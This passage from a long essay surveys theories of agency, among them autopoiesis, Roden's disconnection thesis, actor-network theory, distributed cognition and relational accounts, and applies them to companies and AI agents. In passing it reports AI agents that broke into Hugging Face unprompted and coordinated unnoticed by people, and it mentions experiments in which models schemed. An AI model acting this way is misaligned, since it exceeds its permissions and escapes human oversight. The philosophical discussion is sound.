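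Mutual information ignores which outcomes a system brings about. A firm that expands after every profitable year and shrinks after every loss gets the same score as one that does the reverse. That difference matters a great deal when trying to work out what the firms want.

A low score is not evidence against agency either, because a well-disciplined organisation can score badly when its members all know what it is doing. Suppose a company's current policy is equally likely to be either of two options, and three clerks each keep a copy and always follow it. The policy predicts the company's next action perfectly, which provides one bit of information, but each clerk's copy provides the same bit. Riedl's formula subtracts the clerks' three bits from the company's one, giving 1 − 3 = −2.

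### One unit or many

These measures are more useful for deciding how many units there are. Rajpal, von Stengel and colleagues (2025), in *Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems*, calculated Krakauer's organismal score for groups of species in a simulated ecosystem and divided each score by the number of species in the group. At low mutation rates, groups of three to nine species scored higher than single species. Single species scored highest when the mutation rate was close to the level at which no species could persist. The best unit for prediction changed with conditions, although the rules of reproduction stayed the same. A company might similarly behave as one unit in an ordinary year and as several competing departments in a crisis.

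Observation alone is not enough to tell whether exact copies are separate individuals or parts of one. If two branches of a bank run the same software on the same data, either branch's records perfectly predict the other's, whether or not the branches are connected. Doubrovinski (2026), in *Individuality from information and intervention*, therefore combines information measures with experiments. In the bank example, an investigator would alter an entry at one branch and see whether anything changed at the other. Doubrovinski applies the method to a system nobody would call an agent, a grid of cells that follow a parity rule, and proves that a square pattern in it splits into four separate individuals.

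A company that uses ten AI agents to review contracts may want to know how many independent opinions it is getting. If all ten miss the same faulty clauses, it has something closer to one reviewer. Liu (2026), in *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI*, uses the term "pseudo-diversity" for groups whose members make the same errors. The company can check for this by planting faults in test contracts and comparing which ones each agent misses, without deciding whether the agents want anything.

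## Self-maintenance as a test of agency

Information measures cannot show whether anything is good or bad for a system. For living things, the obvious standard is survival, since a bacterium that finds no sugar dies. Several biologists and philosophers think agency begins with this need to survive. In their view, an agent is a system that has to work to keep itself going and adjusts its behaviour accordingly. Such a system needs no beliefs, intentions or values, which makes the approach attractive for studying companies.

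The idea comes from the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, who in the 1970s described a living cell as a network of processes that produces its own parts. Reactions inside the cell build the membrane, and the membrane holds in the chemicals that the reactions need. Maturana and Varela called this autopoiesis, or self-production. Varela used "autonomy" for the same circular arrangement in systems, living or not. In *Does AI Have The Wrong Logic For Life?*, Frank (2026) writes that Varela contrasted the logic of autonomy with the engineer's logic of control, which describes a thing from the outside by its parts and how they interact.

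### Three conditions for a minimal agent

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, turned this tradition into a test with three conditions:

- Individuality: the system marks itself off from its surroundings. A desk, a lamp and a computer form a "workplace" only because it suits somebody to group them.
- Interactional asymmetry: the system itself alters the terms on which it interacts with its surroundings.
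- Normativity: it does so to meet a standard that comes from its own organisation. A planet cannot fail to obey the laws of motion, but a bacterium can fail to find food.

They show with examples why an agent has to meet all three.

| Case | Individual? | Source of the interaction? | Serves a norm of its own? | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if it benefits the cell | No |
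| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten whose mother is warming it | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Asymmetry is the hardest of these to define. It cannot simply mean supplying the energy, because a gliding bird acts although the wind carries it. Statistics do not help much either, since someone who dives off a cliff and someone who slips off it fall in nearly the same way. The difference is that the diver's own muscles changed his situation from standing on rock to falling. Barandiaran and colleagues write this as follows:

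dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S), where p is part of Q

S is the state of the system, E is the state of its environment, and Q is the set of conditions that govern how each affects the other. The first two equations are symmetrical. The last one breaks the symmetry because the system changes some of the conditions (p) for some period T. Barandiaran and colleagues admit that the modeller often has to choose what to treat as a condition and what as an ordinary variable.

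Their full definition of an organisation that would meet all three conditions is a network of processes that each depend on at least one other, enable at least one other, and would run down if isolated. The network needs certain things from its environment, and it changes how it interacts with that environment in ways that help maintain some of its own processes. Living things qualify, but the definition does not require life, since the processes could be habits or patterns of brain activity. The definition excludes systems that only optimise a function somebody else has fixed. Barandiaran and colleagues leave collective agency for later work.

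### A ferry company

Suppose a company runs the only ferry to a small island. Fares pay the crew and the mechanics, who keep the boats running, and the boats bring in fares. If any of this stops for long, the rest stops too. The company raises fares when fuel is expensive and cuts winter sailings when few people travel, and it has to do such things to stay solvent. It seems to meet all three conditions. *An existing, ecologically-successful genus of collectively intelligent artificial creatures* (Kuipers, 2012) similarly describes corporations as artificial creatures that act on their own behalf.

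The individual identified by this test may not match the registered company. The island's hotel depends on the ferry for its guests, and the ferry depends on the hotel for many of its passengers, so the definition places the hotel inside the network. The company's gift shop, which loses money, may fall outside it because no other process depends on the shop. The individual is then roughly the island's tourist trade.

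The company's norms are also hard to identify. It must stay solvent to survive, but its owners could close it while it is profitable and sell the harbour land. Di Paolo, one of the three who proposed the conditions, is wary of treating societies as organisms. In *Overcoming Autopoiesis* (2010), he quotes G. K. Chesterton's remark that "because every man is a biped, fifty men are not a centipede". Chesterton argued that doctors may disagree about what is wrong with a patient but know they are trying to restore health, whereas people disagree about what a healthy society would be. Similarly, the ferry's owners, its crew and the islanders could agree on every fact about the company and still disagree about whether it would be healthier with half the sailings and twice the profit. Survival gives the company a minimal norm, but an investigator can learn little from it about what else the company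 is trying to do.

### Hillside and the candle flame

The delivery platform's software alone fails the test. Engineers programmed it to minimise delivery times, and it would keep doing so even if this were bankrupting the company. The software, managers and couriers together are more like the ferry company, because they need income and can change how they operate to get it.

Whether the withdrawal from Hillside counts as an action of this larger system depends on whether deliveries there make money. Suppose an average delivery there costs the company £6. If it brings in £4, staying away helps keep the company going. If it brings in £8, the withdrawal is like a Parkinson's tremor, since it arises within the system but does not serve the system's needs. Yet the couriers and the software would behave identically in both cases. One could avoid this odd result because the definition requires an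 action to help maintain only *some* of the system's processes, and staying away helps couriers keep earning their bonuses. But on that reading, almost anything a company does regularly would count as its action.

The Hillside loop of delays, refusals and falling orders may even qualify as an individual in its own right, because each process sustains another and the loop re-established itself after the manager added extra couriers for two weeks.

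In *I Act Therefore I Live?*, Tomczyk (2024) raises a similar problem about hurricanes and candle flames, which also maintain themselves for a while through exchanges with their surroundings. One answer she reports is Di Paolo's distinction between self-production and adaptivity. An adaptive system can regulate its behaviour when conditions threaten it. A bacterium can do this by swimming away from poison, but a flame cannot respond to a shortage of wax. Hillside's loop is more like the flame. When the extra couriers arrived, the software applied the same rule as before, so the service lapsed again. The residents had reason to expect the pattern to return, but its return is not evidence that anything was defending it.

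### Organisations with living parts

Tomczyk concludes that a person using a device can form a single agent with it, and that some groups are agents too. But in both cases the living people supply the motives. John Mingers, who studies systems and management, has objected that groups do not really produce themselves. A company does not make its employees the way a cell makes its own molecules, and employees can leave when they like and belong to several organisations at once.

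The sociologist Niklas Luhmann avoided this objection by treating a social system as made up of communications instead of people. Each communication gives rise to others, as when a booking at the ferry company leads to a ticket, then a boarding list, then an instruction to the crew. The system determines which messages count. Mingers replied that Luhmann had not explained how communications arise from interactions between people. That gap matters less in a company where software writes and answers most of the messages, though people still have to run the software.

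Having living parts doesn't by itself disqualify an organisation as an agent, since a human body consists of living cells. But the body's needs can conflict with those of its cells. For example, the cells between a fetus's fingers die so that the fingers can separate. To show that an organisation has norms of its own, an investigator might look for similar conflicts, such as a company that survives by adopting a policy that harms everyone who works there. The investigator would still have to show that the policy didn't serve the company's owners.

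Where we draw the boundary also affects the result. Fred Cummins pointed out that the kitten's movement has an outside cause only if we treat its mother as part of its environment. If we treat the kitten and its family as one system, the movement comes from inside and the family meets all three conditions. Tomczyk accepts that observers can therefore identify different agents depending on what they are studying. This makes the test easier to apply to organisations, but it weakens the claim that an agent, unlike a workplace, draws its own boundary.

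### Purposes of one's own

Shea's distinction between imposed purposes and an agent's own does not depend on what the agent is made of. He thinks AI systems could come to have purposes of their own, and sees "tiny hints" of this already. But on Shea's view, pursuing goals that its developers did not want is not enough to give an AI system its own purposes, so the agents that broke into Hugging Face would not have gained them just by disobeying OpenAI. He adds that developers could choose to make AI systems more powerful while keeping them as tools.

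An organisation that contains people is harder to classify, because its members have their own purposes but its founders gave it a purpose from outside. The American charity now called the March of Dimes was founded in 1938 to fight polio. Once a vaccine had made that task much less urgent, the charity began working on birth defects instead of closing. This could mean that it had acquired its own purpose of continuing to exist, or that its staff and volunteers wanted to keep working together and found another good cause. Shea's distinction helps to frame this question, but the change of cause does not show which interpretation is correct.

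In *Representation and Agency* (2026), Shea also argues that systems become more agentive as they get better at keeping their representations consistent and their behaviour directed at a unified purpose. The delivery company does poorly by this standard when a manager pays for couriers to serve Hillside and the software sends them elsewhere.

Engineers have tried to make AI systems less dependent on goals from outside. Some systems reward themselves for getting better at predicting or controlling their surroundings, which researchers call intrinsic motivation. Even so, *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) concludes that no AI system yet has norms that arise from its own organisation. Another proposal is to have a system maximise its "empowerment", roughly how much its actions can influence what it later perceives. A robot that did this would avoid damage, since a broken robot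 can influence very little. *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (2018) cites tentative claims by Christian Guckelsberger and Christoph Salge that empowerment could help artificial systems meet the requirements of autonomy. But engineers would still have written the formula, and the robot would follow it whether or not that kept it running.

### Responsibility and constitutive autonomy

Sebastian Benthall and Christoph Salge apply these ideas to the law. According to Legal Theory Blog's *Benthall & Salge on AI and Legal Responsibility* (2026), they reject the view that legal responsibility is merely a fiction that society attributes. They hold that an entity can be legally responsible only if it has intrinsic motivations, and that it has these only if it has "constitutive autonomy". By this they mean that it consists of mutually supportive processes that bring it into being and keep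 it viable. They propose four tests, which give a mixed result for the ferry company:

- Self-production: the company trains its crews and repairs its boats, but it does not produce the people or build the boats.
- Organisational closure: its main activities depend on and sustain one another.
- Precariousness: those activities would run down without one another.
- Boundary formation: the company decides whom to employ, but company law determines much of what belongs to it.

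Benthall and Salge apply their tests to children, corporations, autonomous vehicles and AI agents, and find that the results match settled legal consensus, for example that companies can be liable. Yet shipowners often place each ship in a separate company that has no staff. That company may owe compensation for an oil spill, though it does not produce or regulate anything by itself. Constitutive autonomy therefore does not seem necessary for every kind of legal responsibility. It cannot be sufficient either, since a newborn baby has it and is not legally responsible for anything.

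Companies that replace their staff with AI agents raise a further problem. If a company has intrinsic motivations only because its people do, it would gradually lose those motivations, and its capacity to be responsible, as the people left. It would still have its contracts, debts and power to cause harm. Benthall and Salge could avoid this problem by attributing the motivations to the company's organisation as a whole, but they would then have to explain why a similar organisation of AI agents without a company could not have them too.

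### Roden's Wide Human

The philosopher David Roden requires less of an agent. He mainly asks whether technology could produce powerful agents that are no longer human, and what "no longer human" would mean. *The Disconnection Thesis* (Roden, 2013) starts from the observation that people and their technology depend on each other. Nobody can do long division without learned methods and symbols, and a city or a financial market would stop without people, much as an animal dies without its vital organs. Roden calls this interdependent system the "Wide Human". It includes people, domesticated animals, languages, legal codes, mobile phones and toothbrushes. A thing belongs to the Wide Human as long as it depends on the system for its own functioning and contributes to the system's operation.

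A "wide descendant" is anything that a technical process produces from some part of the Wide Human or from an earlier wide descendant. It could be a modified human, an AI system or something nobody has thought of yet. A wide descendant becomes posthuman if technical change leads it to leave the Wide Human and function independently, or if it descends from something that has already left. Roden calls this disconnection, and compares it with the way a new species separates from an old one. He defines it by who depends on whom, so he does not need a list of properties that make us human.

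In 2013 Roden wrote that AI systems could not disconnect because people built, maintained and powered them. This is still true of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because they ran in data centres that people operate. A company run entirely by AI agents would also belong to the Wide Human if it bought electricity from a power station with human staff and relied on courts to enforce its contracts. Every existing organisation of people and machines therefore fails to disconnect. Some may still be agents, because disconnection tests independence from humanity rather than agency.

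*Disconnection at the Limit* (Roden 2018) describes a minimal agent as a system that maintains itself. Roden's test of agency is functional autonomy, the system's capacity to exploit the world to survive while becoming useful to other things. Arthritis reduces a person's functional autonomy, and a new skill increases it. Daryl Wennemann reserves true agency for persons who can answer to reasons and belong to a moral community, but functional autonomy requires none of this, nor any particular beliefs or values.

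The ferry company would gain functional autonomy if it learned to run its boats on two kinds of fuel, and lose some if its only mechanic retired. Its usefulness also helps it survive, because the islanders will press the government for a subsidy if it gets into trouble. But Roden gives no formula for combining a system's independence with its usefulness, and the two can conflict. A company that makes itself indispensable to one large customer may become more secure for a while but also more dependent.

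The measure also does not specify what has to survive. Suppose the ferry company sells its boats and earns its income by renting out its harbour buildings. The legal entity has survived, but the network of crews, boats and fares has not. An investigator has to decide which of the two she is studying before she can say whether its functional autonomy has risen or fallen. Her answer will not identify the company's aims, since an honest charity and a fraudulent one have different aims but may be equally good at obtaining money from donors.

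### An agent that can rewrite itself

Roden thinks some agents might be so different from us that the language of beliefs and desires would not apply to them. His example is a "hyperplastic" agent, which could make arbitrarily fine changes to its own structure without losing the ability to make more. The argument can be set out in steps:

1. An agent's mental states depend on its physical states.
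2. But nobody can infer the mental facts from the physical facts, or the reverse.
3. So a hyperplastic agent planning a change to its structure could not work out what it would believe or want afterwards. It could not even rule out that the change would delete its belief that Lima is the capital of Peru.
4. Ideas of belief and desire would therefore be useless to it in deciding what to become.
5. Since we rely on those ideas to understand one another, we would not be able to interpret it.

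Roden calls the assumption about mind and body modest. The first step is a form of supervenience, which almost all philosophers accept in some sense. Given only this step, an agent that stores an exact description of its present structure can later restore that structure and expect to recover its present beliefs, at least if those beliefs depend on nothing outside the agent.

The second step is a much stronger claim than it looks. Many philosophers who deny that mental states reduce to physical ones still allow rough generalisations between the two. Davidson, for example, denied only that strict laws connect them. Anaesthetists can predict that a drug will make a patient unconscious without a theory that reduces consciousness to chemistry. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues changed some of a language model's parameters so that its output placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They could predict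 the model's output from the change, whether or not the model believed the tower was there.

Roden could reply that such generalisations hold only for familiar structures, and that a hyperplastic agent could keep moving to unfamiliar ones. But the agent could also copy itself, change the copy and observe what the copy does. It could then use Dennett's method to attribute beliefs and desires to the copy from its behaviour rather than its wiring. This would fail only if the copy's behaviour showed no pattern that such attributions could capture.

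Even if the agent planned purely in physical terms, for example by choosing changes that use less energy, it would need some standard for preferring one change to another. A standard that guides what it does is close to a desire in the thin sense. The argument also infers whether the agent has beliefs and desires from whether it finds it useful to think of itself as having them. A person who never thinks about her beliefs still has them, and others may find it useful to attribute them to her. So Roden gives a reason to doubt that our psychology would suit every possible agent, but does not show that a hyperplastic agent would have no beliefs or desires.

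Roden himself was more cautious in *The Disconnection Thesis*. He said we have no grounds for thinking that humans could not, in principle, interpret posthumans, and suggested that the technology that created posthumans might also provide interfaces for understanding them.

Organisations are nowhere near hyperplastic. A company can change its managers, its charter and its line of business, but contracts, laws and staff habits limit how far and how fast it can change. Before a merger, directors can often reasonably guess what the merged company will pursue. The argument is therefore no reason to stop asking about the goals of existing firms.

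### An agent nobody could recognise

Hyperplasticity is also a problem for Roden's own test. A minimal agent maintains itself, but a hyperplastic agent need not preserve a boundary, a temperature or any other fixed feature except its capacity to change. In *Disconnection at the Limit*, Roden accepts that such an agent would not be self-maintaining in any familiar biological sense, and that we might not be able to recognise it as an agent.

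Roden presents the result as a dilemma. If there can be agents that nobody could recognise, the concept of agency applies to things we could never apply it to, which seems absurd. If there cannot, agents are just whatever our present practices lead us to call agents, which does not help us think about a future without us. His argument leaves no criterion of agency, and therefore no criterion for telling when a disconnection has occurred, because only agents can disconnect. He does not want to count a ruin or a discarded phone as posthuman just because it has stopped serving human purposes. He suggests that we could learn what posthumans are like only by making them or becoming them.

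This is a serious problem for a theory of every possible agent. It matters less for an investigator studying a ferry company, which must keep its boats, staff and accounts in order. She can still use functional autonomy to compare such organisations, as long as she does not treat a low score as proof that something is not an agent.

### Agency by the size of its goals

Michael Levin, a biologist at Tufts University, proposed in 2019 that we compare agents by how far their goals can extend in space and time. A bacterium pursues nearby sugar over the next few minutes. A dog can guard a house but cannot try to affect what happens in another town next month. A person can work for a cause that will succeed only after her death. Levin calls this range a "cognitive light cone", after the diagrams physicists use to show which events can affect one another.

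He applies the idea to groups of cells. When a salamander loses a leg, its cells build a new one and stop when it is complete, although no single cell has a leg as its goal. On his account, the goals of cancer cells have shrunk to their own growth. Companies could also have goals on a larger scale than those of any of their members. A pension fund may have to plan for payments 60 years from now, when most of its present staff will be dead. The delivery platform covers a whole city, but its weekly bonus directs couriers' efforts only a few days ahead.

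These comparisons assume that the system has a goal. A 500-year lease affects how land is used for centuries, but the lease itself has no goal. Levin's best evidence comes from experiments in which researchers disturb a system and check whether it reaches the same result by a different route. His laboratory produced tadpoles with eyes and jaws in the wrong places, and many of them still developed largely normal faces. A pension fund would need to pass a similar test. Its goal would extend to 2080 if it changed its investments whenever its forecast for that year worsened, but the date in its documents would prove very little if the fund only followed a formula written in 1990.

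Some biologists think it goes too far to call every organism an agent. *Biological agency* finds no support in current biology for the claim that physiology, development and natural selection cannot explain organisms' agency. Svensson (2026), in *Why agency and natural purpose should be kept out of evolutionary biology*, likewise wants to remove both concepts from that field. These objections concern what agency adds to biological explanations, so one could accept them and still call a bacterium an agent in a thin sense. But they make it harder to argue from the agency of bacteria to that of companies. If chemistry and selection fully explain why a bacterium swims towards sugar, calling it an agent may be convenient but unnecessary, and the same may be true of a firm.

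### The technosphere

The largest candidate is the technosphere, a concept the geoscientist Peter Haff developed in work published in 2014. It consists of the world's linked systems of energy, transport, communication, industry and government, and the people who operate them. Haff argued that it behaves in some ways like a natural system that nobody controls. Most people have to do some work that keeps it running, but almost none of them can influence it as a whole. It also has to provide most people with conditions in which they can survive and work.

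The technosphere overlaps heavily with Roden's Wide Human, and it meets part of the test for individuality, since power stations need railways or pipelines, which need power. It also changes its surroundings on an enormous scale. There is much weaker evidence that it has norms of its own. Burning fossil fuels sustains the technosphere in the short run but damages the climate on which farms and cities depend. The threat to the ozone layer did lead to a correction in 1987, when governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying it, but the actions of scientists and diplomats can explain this without assuming that the technosphere as a whole has a goal.

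Roden also rejects the idea that planetary technology is an autonomous monster with efficiency as its principle. In his view, technology as a whole does not comply with any norm. That may be too strong, but Haff's evidence does not refute it. A system that nobody controls does not necessarily control itself, as the traffic jam on the circular track illustrates.

It would also be very hard to test whether the technosphere has goals. There is only one, so researchers cannot compare it with others that face different conditions, and they cannot experiment on it from outside. They could still use a supposed goal to forecast, for instance, how energy use will respond to an oil shortage. But these forecasts would be evidence for the goal only if they were more accurate than forecasts based on how markets and governments respond to the shortage.

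## Agency as a relation between people and things

Every test so far has started with a candidate, such as a company, a piece of software or the whole technosphere, and checked whether it has what an agent needs. The result has often depended on where the investigator drew the candidate's boundary. Some sociologists and philosophers conclude that this approach is mistaken, because agency arises between people and things and no single part possesses it.

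### The gun and the speed bump

The best-known approach of this kind is actor-network theory, which Michel Callon, Bruno Latour and John Law developed in the 1980s, mainly from studies of scientists and engineers. *A Collective of Humans and Nonhumans* (Latour, 1999) starts from the American argument over gun control. One side says that guns kill people, which suggests that carrying a gun can turn an angry citizen into a killer. The National Rifle Association replies that people kill people. On that view, a gun makes killing faster but doesn't change whether the person carrying it is good or bad.

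Latour thinks both sides wrongly assume they know what the person and the gun are before the two come together. Suppose an angry man wants to hurt someone, isn't strong enough, and picks up a gun. If he does only what he first intended, the gun was a mere tool. If he ends up doing what the gun is for, the gun has taken over. Latour believes a third outcome is more common, in which the man and the gun together acquire a goal that neither had before. The man wanted only to injure, but with a gun in his hand he wants to kill. The actor is then a "citizen-gun", and Latour calls the change of goal "translation".

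This is an illustration, and it takes experiments to find out whether guns change what people want. In 1967 Leonard Berkowitz and Anthony LePage found that angry students gave another person more electric shocks when a rifle and a revolver lay on the table. Later studies have had mixed results.

Latour's other main example is a speed bump on a university campus. Drivers slow down for either a sign or a bump, but they obey the sign for the students' sake and slow down for the bump to protect their own suspension. The engineers have delegated a police officer's task to concrete, and this changes the task. The bump works day and night, but unlike an officer, it can't make an exception for an ambulance.

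In an essay on seat belts, Latour compares a driver who buckles up from habit with one whose car will not start until he does. In both cases, a police officer at the roadside would see a driver and car that together obey the law. Latour writes that "Boeing 747s do not fly, airlines fly," and concludes from such cases that purposeful action and intentionality are properties of institutions, not of objects or humans.

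Something can be necessary to a process, and closely coupled to it, without being part of it. The philosophers Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa have made this point about theories that the mind extends into tools. A pilot couldn't fly to São Paulo without airports, mechanics and ticket counters, but it doesn't follow that her intention to fly there belongs to the airline. Similarly, each speaker means what she says, even though she had to learn the language from other people.

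### Tracing a network

Actor-network theorists describe people and things in the same terms. They use the word "actant" for anything, human or not, that makes a difference to what happens. Latour says the purpose is to avoid deciding at the outset which parts are active subjects and which are passive objects, not to credit things with minds. His lecture *How Better to Register the Agency of Things* gives the example of cotton. Someone at a laboratory bench first sees a pad of cotton absorb water, and people only later call cotton "hydrophilic" and treat absorption as one of its properties. An analyst should likewise record what something does before saying what it is.

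Latour lists seven stages through which separate things become what looks like one thing. For the delivery platform they might run as follows:

1. Disinterest: the restaurants, the couriers, the software and the stairs of Hillside have nothing to do with one another.
2. Interest: a restaurant cannot reach customers across the city, so it signs up with the platform.
3. A new goal: the restaurant, which wanted to cook well, now wants dishes that survive a bicycle ride. The couriers, who wanted a wage, now want a punctuality score.
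4. An obligatory passage point: every order has to go through the software's predicted delivery time.
5. Alignment: the parts work in a regular sequence.
6. Black-boxing: people use the arrangement without looking inside it.
7. Punctualisation: everyone speaks of "the platform" as a single thing.

The analyst usually works backwards from a breakdown, because the parts of an arrangement are hard to notice while it runs smoothly. Latour's example is an overhead projector that nobody notices until it breaks, when people become aware of the lens, the bulb and the repairmen it depends on. In Hillside the breakdown is the missing meals. The analyst asks what happened to one late order, notes everything that affected it, including both the stairs and the managers, and then asks how each came to be there. She finds the same loop of delays, refusals and longer predictions that an engineer would find.

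Tracing the loop also shows the analyst that all the pressures meet in the predicted time. But the method has no rule for when to stop. She could go on to the masons who built the stairs and the quarry that supplied the stone, and Latour himself asks how far back one should go. In practice she stops when she has what she needs, so she still chooses a boundary, but at the end of the inquiry instead of the beginning.

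### Speaking for the scallops

Callon's most famous study, from 1986, is about three marine biologists who wanted to restore the scallops of St Brieuc Bay in Brittany. They needed the fishermen to leave the bay alone for a while, other scientists to accept their results, and scallop larvae to attach themselves to underwater collectors. Callon described the fishermen, scientists and larvae alike as parties to a negotiation. When the larvae later failed to attach and the fishermen raided the bay, he described both as deserting the biologists.

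In *Epistemological chicken*, Collins and Yearley (1992) asked how Callon could know what the larvae had done. A sociologist can interview fishermen, but to learn what larvae did, he must either take the biologists' word or do marine biology without the training. They argued that sociologists depend on human experts to learn what things do, so an account that treats things as actors ends up deferring to those experts. They thought this a step backwards for a field that had set out to examine scientists' authority.

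In *Don't throw the Baby out with the Bath school!*, Latour and Callon (1992) took their critics to be accusing them of bringing back naturalism and technical determinism. They replied that these critics recognise only two kinds of explanation, by nature or by society, whereas actor-network theory studies how people come to sort things into these two categories.

A witness can tell us about something real, so the objection doesn't show that larvae do nothing. But it does show how much an analyst may depend on her witnesses, a practical difficulty that the reply doesn't remove. Anybody can watch cars slow down at a bump, but only people with access to the delivery company's records can see how its software ranked an order from Hillside. Unless the analyst can test the software herself, her account of what it "does" will restate the engineers' account.

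### Pickering's middle position

The sociologist Andrew Pickering wanted to keep the idea that machines have agency but drop the claim that they are just like people. According to Spinuzzi (2004), who reviewed his book, Pickering complained that actor-network theorists describe what things do in the world but retreat to talking about signs when challenged. A scallop and a fisherman can both be characters in a text, but only the fisherman actually plans for next year.

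In *The Mangle of Practice*, Pickering (1993) grants machines agency, in the sense that they do things no unaided person could do, but reserves intention for people. His main example is the physicist Donald Glaser, who in the early 1950s built a chamber of hot liquid in which passing particles left trails of bubbles. Glaser hoped to study cosmic rays with a small device of his own instead of joining a large team at a particle accelerator. He planned to trigger the chamber whenever a particle came through, as physicists did with older detectors, but the particle's trace was gone by the time the chamber responded. After trying other arrangements, he took the chamber to an accelerator, where he knew in advance when particles would arrive.

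Pickering calls this alternation of resistance and adjustment a "dance of agency". The chamber had no intentions, but working with it changed Glaser's. In *New Ontologies* Pickering generalises the idea to a world in which people and things keep changing form as they interact.

This fits Hillside better than Latour's symmetry does. The manager's extra couriers made no lasting difference there. If she decides that the district isn't worth the trouble, a person will then intend to withdraw, although she would not have formed that intention without the software. Pickering's line is harder to apply to AI agents. He drew it between physicists and equipment such as bubble chambers, which don't make plans. The agents that attacked Hugging Face assigned tasks and wrote down what they would do next, so anyone who wants to reserve intention for people must also explain why those plans don't count.

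### Finding a ship's position

In *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins described how a team navigated a US Navy helicopter carrier, which he called the *Palau*. Close to land, the team worked out the ship's position every few minutes. Sailors on each side of the ship sighted landmarks through a telescope mounted over a compass display and reported the bearings by telephone. Another sailor wrote the bearings in a log, and a plotter drew each one as a line on the chart. Three lines should meet at a point, and if they formed a large triangle, somebody had made a mistake.

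The sailors at the telescopes didn't need to know where the ship was, and the plotter didn't need to see the landmarks. Some of the necessary knowledge was in the chart, which recorded the work of earlier surveyors, and the plotting tool let the plotter line up an edge instead of doing trigonometry. Hutchins concluded that the team and its instruments formed a computing system with abilities different from those of any member.

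His best evidence comes from a day when the main compass failed as the ship was entering harbour. The sailors could now measure only the angle between a landmark and the ship's bow, so the team had to calculate:

true bearing = angle from the bow + magnetic compass heading + two corrections

If the angle is 40 degrees, the compass heading is 150, and the corrections are 2 and 14, the bearing is their sum, 206. Calculating the bearings of three landmarks separately takes nine additions. It takes only five if one first adds the heading and corrections to get 166, then adds each angle to that.

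At first the crew worked in no fixed order and made errors. After a while they arrived at a stable, efficient way of sharing the arithmetic. Hutchins analysed the recordings and found that although some of the changes were deliberate, nobody had designed the new arrangement as a whole. Each man had adapted to what the others were passing to him.

This is stronger evidence than the story of the gun, because Hutchins observed the steps as they happened. He found that the thinking was spread across the crew and instruments, and his observations show that a group can improve its own method without any member intending the improvement. They don't show that the group had a goal of its own, since everybody on the bridge already wanted to know where the ship was.

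### Cognition without consciousness

N. Katherine Hayles, a literary scholar who writes about technology, goes further in *Unthought* (2017). She defines cognition as interpreting information in a context that gives it meaning, and argues that this doesn't require consciousness. Much of what human brains do never reaches awareness. By her definition, plants and many computer systems are also cognisers. She calls a changing arrangement of people and technical cognisers a "cognitive assemblage". One of her examples is traffic control in Los Angeles, where sensors in the road, computers that adjust the signals, human operators and drivers together determine how traffic flows.

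Hayles excludes things that merely exert force, such as an avalanche, so she can make a distinction that Latour's shared vocabulary obscures. A speed bump affects every car in the same way, while a signal linked to sensors selects a response according to what it detects. An investigator who wants to know which parts of a system may respond differently tomorrow should look first at those that select a response. The definition is still broad, and a critic could say that the count of cars means something only to the engineers who installed the sensors.

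Bisconti, McIntyre and Russo (2024), in *Synthetic Socio-Technical Systems*, find actor-network theory too limited for a related reason. They adopt its idea that agency is the ability to change relations between other actors, which needs no consciousness or intention, but this idea doesn't distinguish a chatbot from a pen, since both have that ability. They think the important difference is that people interact *through* a pen but *with* a chatbot, and that a chatbot produces new meaningful content, which then circulates like anything a person has written.

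### Agency that other people grant

In *Agents Without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle (2025) argue that people ascribe agency as they interact with one another, so it can vary with the observer and the situation. In an experiment they cite, some people who had talked to ChatGPT regarded it as an agent and others did not. They deny that agency is a property an observer could find in a system. Hutchins and Hayles, by contrast, hold that an observer can learn how a system thinks by studying its parts and their connections.

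They borrow a scheme from the linguistic anthropologists N. J. Enfield and Paul Kockelman, in which agency has two sides:

- Flexibility: controlling one's behaviour, composing it to achieve something, and anticipating how others will react.
- Accountability: others praise or blame the behaviour, recognise a right to engage in it, or hold one to a duty.

Timaite and Castelle applied the scheme to six definitions of an agent from AI research in the 1990s. All six included control and composition, but only Cristiano Castelfranchi's included any form of accountability. They argue that accountability is part of agency and depends on how others respond, so nobody can possess agency alone, and it makes no sense to say that a model has 20 per cent more of it than the last one. Dennett also gave the observer a role, but he thought that how well an interpretation predicts is objective.

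A relational account of agency explains some things that an account based on capacities cannot. California has licensed companies to run driverless cars and has also withdrawn permission. When a company loses its licence, its cars' standing on the road changes even though the machines are the same. Timaite and Castelle call this social licensing and recommend it for AI agents. They also suggest asking today's users whether they would blame an agent for failing, expect it to answer for what it did, or give it a present and expect one back.

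This view of agency works less well when nobody is watching. Until somebody noticed the attack on Hugging Face, no human was holding OpenAI's agents to account, yet they were flexible in every sense on the list. If they could have agency only when people ascribed it to them, they had none during that time, and the concept doesn't help anyone notice such an attack. Or the agents may have given one another agency, since they held one another to promises. Timaite and Castelle, who expect humans and the law to ascribe agency, would then have to explain why ascription by other agents didn't count.

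Timaite and Castelle make a better point about some experiments on deception, in which researchers tell a model what it should want to achieve and then report that it schemed. They argue that such a prompt already treats the model as an agent that can anticipate others and carry out a duty. That is a good reason to distrust those experiments, but it doesn't apply to the attack on Hugging Face, which nobody had asked for.

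### What a human overseer contributes

These ideas apply to rules that require a person to oversee a machine, such as the European Union's AI Act, which requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk. In an influential 2018 account, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven argued that people have meaningful control over a system only if it responds to the relevant human reasons and its results can be traced to at least one person.

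Recent critics in the philosophy of technology object that rules requiring human oversight treat the overseer's judgment as unaffected by working with the machine. People who work with automated advice tend to rely on it too much, and they lose skills they no longer practise. An operator who is included because she can stay alert and reason well can also get bored.

One response defines agency by impact, so anything that affects the activities of the people concerned is an agent, whether it does so by setting goals, sensing, evaluating, acting, designing or regulating. On this view, an ultrasound machine is an agent for a doctor who relies on its images but not for a colleague who ignores them. Likewise, a doctor who approves whatever the software recommends has less agency than the software, even though she makes the final decision. This definition also avoids a problem with the idea that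 only combinations can act. A radar and its operator belong to a unit, the unit to an army, and the army to an alliance, so the only agent left would be too large for anyone to regulate. If agency depends on impact, each level can be an agent.

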